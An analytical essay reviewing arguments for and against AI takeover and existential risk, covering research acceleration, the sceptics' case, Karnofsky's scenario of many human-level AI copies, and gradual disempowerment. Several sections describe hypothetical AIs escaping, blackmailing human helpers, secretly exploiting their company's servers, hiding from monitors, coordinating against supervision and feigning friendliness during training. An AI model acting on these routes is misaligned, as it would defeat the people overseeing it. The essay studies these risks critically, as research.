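In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That is a large increase, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude takes over the easiest tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, the share could rise a lot while the pace hardly changes.

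Anthropic has been more cautious about pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in an August risk assessment that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report on a model released in September, also reports no sustained doubling of pace.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close this is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would compound to make research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15%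 gain would make it four times as productive.

The sceptics are therefore probably right about the present. The feedback loop exists, but it doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. The estimate is less reassuring about the future, because Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, and because an error of a few percentage points in either number could reverse the answer. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

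According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that the trend will stall, because the curves show no sign of flattening yet. This is a weak argument, since growth that will later level off can look exponential for a long time, as population growth did.

An acceleration in AI research might also be limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A system could become very good at improving its own test scores without getting much better at running a company or planning a coup.

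### Intelligence and power

Even if AI became far more intelligent, it would still have to turn that intelligence into power, and many sceptics think this would be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans owe theirs mostly to knowledge and tools, since modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power. People will have AI among their tools, so a rogue system would face humans with AI, whereas writers usually compare a superintelligence with unaided humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the usual concept of superintelligence "incoherent".

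They expect AI to spread slowly. In slides on the same work, Narayanan separates invention, which produces methods such as language models, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people start using the products and change how they work. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a model's test results don't measure how useful a product built on it will be. A hospital, for example, can't replace its diagnostic procedures on the day a better model comes out.

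Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put bias, job losses, inequality, surveillance, concentrated power and damage to democracy ahead of a rogue superintelligence. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means preparing societies to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

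Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts in a year or two, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover, because an AI that sought power would not wait for customers to adopt it. Adoption has also been quick in software, where AI research takes place. The Next Web reports that one product, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim, because programming has few of the safety rules that slow down medicine, but it does suggest that slow adoption in industries like medicine tells us little about how quickly AI will spread in software.

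The difference between intelligence and power can also count against the sceptics. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, attributes an AI system's effect on the world to its intelligence, knowledge and control (the actions it is able and allowed to take). A brilliant system with no control achieves almost nothing, but a mediocre one with a great deal of control can do enormous harm, much as a foolish ruler can. If power comes mainly from access and authority, a lack of superintelligence is only a limited protection.

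### The sudden break

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their one-try argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth.

Kraus guesses that they have human evolution in mind. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzees' brains, but human abilities are far greater, and AI might cross a similar threshold. He thinks it is far from certain that AI will. If there is no threshold, developers can use each generation of AI to make the next one safer, and what they learn from one generation should apply to the next.

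Collier (2025) makes the criticism more sharply in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*. She worries about superintelligent AI herself, but she finds that the book mentions "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, in only two sentences of the introduction and never defends it. She also thinks the record so far counts against a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Progress has also followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

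Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of Collier's review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees. She says that without a radical break, it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Both have some merit. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could win if it tried, and nobody will have seen how such a system behaves when it knows that it could win, so the Mars comparison keeps some of its force even without a sudden jump. But slow progress would give people years of experience with systems almost as capable, probably including some failed attempts to seize control, which would make the last step less uncertain. The danger can be real without a fast takeoff, but the confidence in the book's title is justified only if something like one happens.

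The dispute also affects policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of 2024's most powerful graphics chips without international monitoring. As Collier notes, this ban makes most sense if the danger is a single AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. If many systems improve gradually, there is more to gain from studying today's models and using some to monitor others.

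### Which doubts sceptics actually voice

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and since revised, gives a rough idea of how common these objections are. It analyses almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the reasoning down into premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared their work and produced the final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

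The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism. Among the optimists' reasons were these:

| Reason for doubting existential risk | Speakers |
|---|---|
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| The real risk is human misuse, not AI acting by itself | 8 |
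| AI lacks the evolved drives that would make it a threat | 5 |
| Computing infrastructure takes years to build, which prevents a fast takeoff | 2 |
| Bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | 1 |

Arguments like Thorstad's are rare in this group. Only two speakers relied on physical and infrastructural constraints, while ten doubted that there was any near-term path to superintelligence. The more common objection is that current progress is narrow and gradual and that general intelligence may need new breakthroughs. This objection is more fragile because a few years of rapid progress could overturn it, and some of the interviews are already eight years old. A shortage of power stations or chip factories would remain a constraint however capable the models became.

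These numbers cover only one podcast's guests, so they don't show what experts generally believe, and an argument's popularity isn't evidence that it is sound. The study is more useful for showing where the two sides disagree. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments and looked for the disagreements that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. About 40% of these were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree mostly about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

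### If the sceptics are right about the leap

Thorstad doesn't claim that refuting the idea of a leap in capability would refute every argument for doom. He commends writers such as Carlsmith for trying to argue without it, but thinks they then have three more things to show. They must explain how AI could dominate the world when rivals and governments have time to respond. They must show that ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people, could add up to an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is far away, they must explain why we should act now, when later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

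On the second burden, Thorstad notes growing agreement that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. This is a serious challenge to predictions of extinction from AI systems that misfire weapons or crash the banks. It is a weaker challenge to predictions of permanent disempowerment, which wouldn't require AI to kill most people. A nuclear war also ends, whereas a hostile AI might go on to hunt survivors or stop them rebuilding.

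The third burden is easier to meet than it looks, because slow progress doesn't mean the danger is distant. AI could improve without a sudden jump and still surpass people at most work within a decade or two. If so, people would have more time than in the story of Sable, but not enough to leave the problem to later generations.

If the sceptics are right that there will be no leap in capability, no single system will race ahead and win before anyone can learn from experience. The claim that doom is nearly certain also becomes much harder to defend. But a sudden disaster might still be possible. Luuk describes a case in which the means of catastrophe already exist and only a narrow barrier, such as a password or an official's approval, keeps an AI from using them. His example assumes a superintelligence, but a less capable system might get through a weak enough barrier.

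The sceptics' evidence about research productivity, chips and hospitals is about speed, so it doesn't rule out the slower routes to doom either. To reject those routes, the sceptics also need to argue that people would use the extra time well. Narayanan and Kapoor propose using it to build resilience. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus observes that this claim would need a book of its own.

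## Takeover by many AI systems of roughly human ability

Thorstad asked how ordinary abilities, such as hacking and making money, could add up to an existential catastrophe. One answer is that a very large number of AI systems might use them together. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2008, comparing many genius-level AIs to a rival tribe, but he thought a superintelligence more likely. Holden Karnofsky based a whole argument on large numbers of AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report.

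Karnofsky assumes that each AI can do exactly what a person could do working remotely from a computer. He also assumes, without yet explaining why, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. He asks only whether they could win, which means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. To show why they might, he imagines a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, even though none of them is superintelligent or can touch anything on Earth.

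This is a good answer to people who think an AI without a body must be harmless. But it leaves out our main advantage, which is that people own, power and repair the computers AI systems run on, and so could switch them off in a way we couldn't switch off another planet. Much of Karnofsky's argument is about how the AIs might overcome this advantage.

### From copies to a secure base

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company that trains the first human-level system could immediately run many copies on the same machines. Karnofsky expects several hundred million, which is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

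The copies could then earn money as programmers, scientists or financial traders, and use it to rent more computing power to run more copies. Some could look for ways to make each copy cheaper to run. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, with an online economy at least as big as the human one.

The AIs would also need human helpers, who could rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AIs could recruit them through deception, blackmail, or an honest promise to treat them better once AI was in charge. Alternatively, the AIs might exploit security holes at the company that runs them and use its servers for their own plans while appearing to do its work.

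Finally, the AIs would need a secure physical base. People who realised what the AIs were doing could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would want property where they could safely keep computers and build robots and weapons. On paper it would belong to a human, so the authorities might not notice it. Once the AIs had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack the base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. From there, the AIs could build an overwhelming army, take control of everyone else's equipment, or release a biological weapon. Some of these plans involve new weapons, but ones that a very large team of human researchers could develop.

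Companies might try to prevent all this by running very few copies. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous because there would be, in a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, rent servers through a human ally, and multiply with little competition. Growing from ten copies to ten million would take twenty doublings, or less than two years at one doubling a month. But each doubling would require twice as many chips and twice as much income, and both would become harder to find and conceal.

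The base is the weakest part of the plan. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs might fit into a small space, perhaps underground, but their electricity supply would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, and that its machines drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. If each copy of an AI needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, one H100 could run roughly one to six copies, so a million copies would use at least as much electricity as 150,000 homes. Better chips would reduce this. The AIs could also spread out among the ordinary customers of commercial data centres, which would make them much harder to find, but people could still switch off the data centres.

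### How many copies?

Karnofsky bases his count on a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that uses the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate the computing power AI might need. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year.

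Neither number is Cotra's central estimate. The running cost is a tenth of hers, and the training run is ten times as large as she expected to be possible by 2036, the date Karnofsky assumes. The count changes a great deal with other assumptions:

| Assumptions | Operations to train | Operations a second to run one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
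| Cotra's central running cost | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| Also her central estimate of the computing power available in 2036 | 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| Training as large as Grok 4's, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |

Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his own, because they imply that human-level AI arrives later and takes much more training. Human-level AI that arrives early and takes less training would therefore start with far fewer copies. The last row of the table uses an estimate of the computing power used to train Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025. If a training run of that size were enough for human-level AI, xAI would start with about as many AI workers as a large technology company has employees.

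A commenter on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's essay checked the number of copies without using the brain as a reference. If a company spends as much on running a model as it spent on training it, the model can produce roughly as much text as it learned from. Suppose the model learned from 30 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a person gets through 240,000 tokens in a working day, that amounts to about half a million years of work. The commenter was largely persuaded by Karnofsky's argument, but expected the number of copies to level off as developers ran out of new text, while the copies kept improving.

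Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates how much human work existing hardware could do. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking for eight hours at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens, so the models' output would match that of 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, often needed far more tokens than a person for the same job. On METR's software tasks, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. If we instead divide OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, we get only about 100,000.

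These figures apply only to tasks that AI could already do, so 7 million "digital workers" could not replace 7 million employees. The first systems to match people at the remaining tasks might also need to run for much longer on each problem. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the same hardware could run only a hundredth as many.

Companies also need their computers for other things. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates very roughly that an AI company might use 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that a company would turn its whole training cluster over to copies of its new model, but the copies that serve customers could take part in a takeover too. In 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents in use on one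 internal platform, about a fifth of the lowest number in the table, but the company's computers could probably run many more.

The hardware for running AI agents is growing quickly. Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) uses projected shipments of computer memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate that the resulting chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's best models, or billions that use cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the best models as 33 million to 171 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

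Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies is therefore plausible for the whole world within a few years, if AI reaches human level. But many companies and governments would own the chips, and no single developer would start with nearly that many copies. A developer with a few hundred thousand copies would have a very capable workforce, but humans would still outnumber the copies by more than ten thousand to one. Before its AIs could take over, they would have to multiply or win over other companies' AIs, and people would have time to respond.

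### Enough power for a catastrophe

AI systems could do terrible damage without being able to defeat everyone. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which allows an AI to dominate the world, from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophe as serious harm on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

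Sotala explains in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that an AI might get this far with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people, even if it were worse than people at everything else. The skill it would need depends on the defences, so a biological attack would take more skill if people were better protected against disease. In some cases it would need no special skill, because anyone with the authority to launch a nuclear power's missiles could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

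The difference between the two kinds of advantage affects when an AI would act. An AI that expects to become strong enough to dominate the world has a good reason to wait, unless a rival might become that strong first. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and expects that to fall to 1% next year, because another company is about to release a stronger system. If it cares only about winning, it should act now, although it will probably lose. Sotala calls one version of this "the wars of the desperate AIs", in which many weak AIs turn against humanity one after another, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He adds that an AI might be trying only to win some independence and protect itself from more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world.

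This makes a disaster easier to believe in without making doom much more likely. The Covid-19 pandemic caused more than ten million deaths by the World Health Organization's estimates, and societies recovered. Sotala links a disaster on this scale to existential catastrophe indirectly, suggesting that it could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that people handle the next dangerous AI project worse. But people might equally respond to ten million deaths by accepting controls on AI that they would have rejected before.

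### Stuxnet, not Skynet

Another kind of scenario involves an AI far more capable than people but no exotic technology. Its slogan is "Stuxnet, not Skynet". Skynet is the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet was a real computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

The scenario begins with an AI adviser that helps an AI company decide how to train its models. Nobody at the company fully understands the adviser, but its advice is so good that nobody wants to give it up. It secretly breaks into rival companies and copies itself into their best systems, so people think several AIs are competing when there is only one. Alternatively, the rival AIs might agree to work together. The company then builds useful, profitable robots and drones, and competition pushes every major power to adopt them.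 Within a few years, AI runs most of the economy and most of the weapons, and the people who are supposed to monitor it rely on screens that it controls.

The AI would first have to automate the economy so that it no longer needed human workers. This would be harder than killing people, which it could do with the drones, a virus made in an automated laboratory, or a war it had provoked. The whole scenario could take twenty years.

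The scenario is a strong reply to the view that the case for doom needs molecular machines, but it still assumes a leap in intelligence. The adviser has to break into well-defended companies and hide its actions from everyone, including other AI systems, for years. The real Stuxnet, which was probably the work of American and Israeli experts, suggests how difficult that is. It fooled the operators of one plant for a while, but security researchers found it in 2010. A large population of human-level AIs might manage many such attacks, but it is much less likely that it could keep them all secret, since each attack gives defenders another chance to discover the plan.

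### Would the copies cooperate?

Copies of the same model have been through the same training, so we might expect them to have similar goals. But similar goals don't always make it easy to cooperate. Copies that all aim to fill the world with as many factories as possible can work together. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, though, they may have to compete for the same computers, much as two equally ambitious people may compete for the same job.

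Cooperation between different companies' AIs is harder to explain, and it was the main point of dispute on LessWrong. One commenter argued that companies would use AI to monitor their AI, and that this would work quite well. Arguments that AIs will conspire usually assume that they can do something humans can't, such as inspect one another's code. The commenter saw no reason why AIs with different owners could do this, when the owners would have every opportunity to inspect their own systems. Karnofsky replied that this argument relied on powerful alignment methods, which not everyone expects to exist, and that he was asking only what would happen if AIs did try to defeat humanity.

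The commenter answered that AIs would still have to trust each other even if they wanted to rebel. Karnofsky had suggested that they could open email accounts and write to one another. The commenter asked whether a human could then pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. Most ways for AIs to establish trust would also help people supervise them, so we shouldn't assume that conspiracy is easy while supervision is hard.

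I find it hard to see a complete answer to this for AIs that need to negotiate.

Copies of one model, however, might not need to exchange messages. Each could work out what the others would do, as members of a family who lose each other in a crowd may all go back to the car. A public event could be the signal to begin. But supervisors also have an advantage, because they can put a model in thousands of fake situations and watch what it does. A copy that couldn't tell a real opportunity from a test would take a large risk by acting.

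### Would other AI systems defend people?

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can overpower the rest. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to cooperate against us. The outcome then depends on how the AIs compare with humans in number and in what they control.

That is true, but it assumes that most AIs would be on the same side. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading companies, although OpenAI and Anthropic could take a larger share in the next few years. If only one company's AI rebelled, it would probably be in the minority, and people could use other AIs to find its copies, fix security holes and protect important systems.

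This gives less protection if AIs go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose that five companies each have a 20% chance of building a misaligned system. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five systems are misaligned is about 1 in 3,000. If all five companies use the same training method, so that they succeed or fail together, it is 1 in 5. Real companies are somewhere in between, because they compete but also copy one another's methods and train their systems on much of the same text.

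A balance of power between AIs might not protect people. European powers held one another in check for centuries while they conquered much of the rest of the world. When another commenter asked how a population of AIs would differ from a rival nation, Karnofsky replied that clashes between nations are often disastrous for the losing side, which this time could be all of humanity. Someone else added that human conquerors usually had a use for the people they defeated, whereas AIs that could do all the work themselves might have none.

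### Would failed attempts give warning?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as individual AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would be enough. In revolutions and civil wars, people often put up with a government for years and then rise against it within days, once they see that others will join them. Misaligned AIs might likewise behave well while companies deploy more and more of them, and act only when they could win together.

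A sceptical commenter drew the opposite lesson from history, arguing that slave revolts usually fail because slave owners expect them and take precautions, and that a rebellion by billions of AIs would be very difficult to organise. Most slave revolts did fail, but Haiti is an important exception. Enslaved people were the great majority of the population there, and they won their independence in 1804. Greater numbers don't guarantee success, but a revolt is much more dangerous when the rebels do most of the work and greatly outnumber everyone else.

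Waiting is also risky for an AI. Another exchange on LessWrong concerned an AI that takes over a supercomputer and hides until it is strong enough to win. A critic objected that people would meanwhile keep building more AIs until one of them attacked first. The hidden AI could prevent this by stopping people from building rivals, but that would reveal it. The scenario's defender suggested that the AI might need to hide for only ten weeks. The critic replied that nobody gains an overwhelming advantage over the world by sitting quietly for ten weeks.

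Companies also replace their models often. A misaligned model that waited might be replaced by one with different goals. This would give it a reason to act early, when it was more likely to fail and people could learn from the attempt. But a model that expected its successors to share its goals, perhaps because it helped train them, could wait, since each new generation would advance those goals without any visible rebellion.

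### Numbers as another kind of leap

Karnofsky does not assume that any single AI is a superintelligence, but a large enough population of AIs might together be one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "collective superintelligence", a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. If 320 million copies of an AI worked day and night, they would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion people with full-time jobs. They could also share what they learned far more easily than people can.

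More workers cannot always make up for a lack of intelligence. A million competent mathematicians might never find a proof that one exceptional mathematician would see. Researchers who share a laboratory also have to take turns with the equipment, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes. But hacking, fraud, persuasion and surveillance divide easily into separate tasks, so having many AI systems would probably help more with these than with inventing a decisive new technology.

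The argument still depends on speed. If hundreds of millions of AI workers appear within a year of the first one, governments will have little time to adjust, even if no individual AI is remarkable. Thorstad's bottlenecks do not prevent this initial jump, because the copies could run on the chips already used to train the system. They do limit later growth, since going from millions of copies to billions would require more chips, power stations and data centres, and people would do much of the work of building them.

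Several commenters thought the scenario artificial because AI would not stay at human level for long. Karnofsky's own AIs do research on making themselves cheaper to run, and his argument doesn't rule out their making themselves smarter too. Forecasters who expect huge numbers of AIs also tend to expect them to surpass human ability. *Counting AGIs*, a collection of estimates, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, which would soon think at least ten times as fast as people. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a leading company runs about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

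If these forecasters are right, a takeover by human-level AI is more an early stage of the scenario in the standard argument than an alternative to it. Karnofsky's argument matters most if they are wrong and AI stays near human ability for years. In that case, the number of AIs would probably grow as fast as people build data centres and find work for them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Karnofsky cites, has described futures of this kind. By the time the AIs could win a fight against humans, people might already have put them in charge of much of what they would otherwise have had to seize.

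## Gradual loss of human control without a takeover

People could hand over control to AI systems gradually, without the systems having to seize it. A company might let AI run its purchasing to save money, a ministry might let AI do its planning, and each decision might seem sensible to the people who made it. Several researchers argue that enough decisions like these could end in existential catastrophe, even if AI improved steadily and no AI planned a rebellion. They differ over what would go wrong and how capable the AI would have to be.

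### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI will make it much easier to achieve goals we can measure quickly, which often aren't the goals we care about. A campaign can learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying thousands of messages and keeping the ones that work. It has no similarly quick way to learn how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Similarly, reported crime may fall without crime itself falling, and people may say they are satisfied without living good lives.

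Institutions already try to improve the numbers they are judged by, but they have limited means of doing so. A police force that wants fewer complaints may find that its best option is to do its job better. With far more powerful tools, it might get fewer complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures. Christiano expects companies to make more and more of their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. In his scenario, investors who wanted to change the world would have advisers skilled at convincing them that they had succeeded.

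People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the economy became harder to understand, they would need AI's help to design the corrections, and that AI would have learned from measurable results too. Many people might sense that something was wrong without agreeing on what it was. People would be getting richer for a while, so even the well-informed could reasonably disagree about whether the world was getting worse.

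All this assumes that AI improves manipulation faster than it improves human judgement. One commenter on the post expected people to use capable AI to reason better, and another expected them to use fairly well-aligned AI to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation. Christiano himself thought people would most likely align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he was describing what might happen if they didn't.

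### Systems that fail together

Training might also produce AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to perform well in training, because developers give more work to systems that do well. Its results could look much like those of a system that wanted to help. If developers favour systems that seem friendly, they may only teach influence-seekers to seem friendly. Christiano doesn't claim to know how often this would happen, and he allows that training might give a system roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to pretend.

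Influence-seeking systems would begin by making themselves useful. A few might fail badly, like an automated company that runs off with the money. If people handled these small-scale failures well, they might see no medium-sized failure to warn them before a large one, which could come during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. Some automated systems would break down in the unfamiliar conditions, making the disaster worse and causing more systems to break down. Once people could no longer restore control, the influence-seeking systems would have little to gain from behaving well.

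This suggests how different companies' AIs could turn against people without negotiating a plan, since each could see from the disaster itself that the old order was collapsing. A commenter objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose, so they would police one another, and that AIs all turning at once is as unlikely as every national leader launching a coup at the same moment. Someone replied that many Chinese commanders did become warlords in the same period, without much coordination. Leaders of rich democracies don't launch coups because they see little to gain from it. It is much harder to say whether an AI with strange goals would see more to gain.

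This part of Christiano's account still ends in a takeover. When a commenter complained that readers thought his story involved no robot armies, he agreed that AI would end up controlling military force. He had not emphasized the armies because he thought people would lose their last chance to prevent the disaster before any army moved.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Christiano's influence-seekers have goals of their own. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which humanity dies out but no single person, company or AI is to blame.

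Critch's scenario begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon manages staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, property, construction and electricity start to trade mostly with one another, because they make deals faster than people can. Robots take over the physical work. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The network of companies, which Critch calls the "production web", can now keep going without anything from outside it.

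For a while, this looks like success. Goods are very cheap, so nobody can show in court that the companies are harming consumers. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with little to audit. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

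Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing everyone towards faster production. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up, so changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one person away. Similarly, fixing or closing one AI company might make little difference while the competition continued.

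The last step is the least convincing. Today's companies also buy a great deal from one another, but people own them, and most of what they make eventually reaches human customers. An economy without human workers could still serve human owners. In Critch's story it stops serving them partly because the companies' real objectives are the opaque results of training, so it is debatable whether competition alone would produce this outcome.

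### Many small harms

A society might also collapse under problems that AI had made worse, even if AI didn't run the economy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event ruins humanity, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her method is systems analysis, which studies how trouble in one part of a system affects the others. A small disturbance, such as a software bug or a trading error, spreads between connected systems and grows if other systems build on the faulty result or if the effects feed back to where they started. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly, like glass shattering under slowly increasing pressure. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*,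 makes a related point using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex, tightly connected system, minor failures can combine into a catastrophe even if each part seems to be working as intended.

Kasirzadeh focuses on the economy, politics and the military. A superintelligence could reach all three at once, with nothing to slow it down. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disrupt a few institutions. The danger comes from how these disruptions interact, so researchers could miss it by studying any one system alone.

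She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous germs. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any news source can't agree on what has happened. Hospitals and communications fail, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another.

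The argument depends on whether damage builds up faster than people can repair it. As an invented example, suppose a society can survive a shock of size 100, and each of five AI-related harms lowers that limit by 15. After all five, the limit is 25, and a shock of 40 destroys the society. But if people repair 10 points of damage after each of the first four harms, the limit is still 65, and the society survives the same shock. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate the rate of damage or repair, and she calls for simulations and better monitoring to fill this gap.

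She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. This explains well how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Her scenario would also leave much of the AI without electricity, so there might be no powerful machines to stop them rebuilding. The case for a terrible disaster is therefore much stronger than the case for an irreversible one.

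### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose control while society kept running. It starts with the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason it gives is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people to do the work. This second reason is easy to overlook because no institution has ever been able to run without people.

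In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because employers need their work. If AI did that work instead, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

Companies would have strong reasons to replace human workers with AI. They can copy an AI worker in moments but must wait years for a person to learn a profession. AI also avoids most of the costs of employing people, such as minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions. People might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer qualified people to hire.

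Governments rely on people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey him, and they sometimes refuse. If AI took over policing and surveillance, a government would have less to fear from its own forces or a revolution. Politicians might still make the decisions in name, while AI systems advised them, wrote the laws and carried them out.

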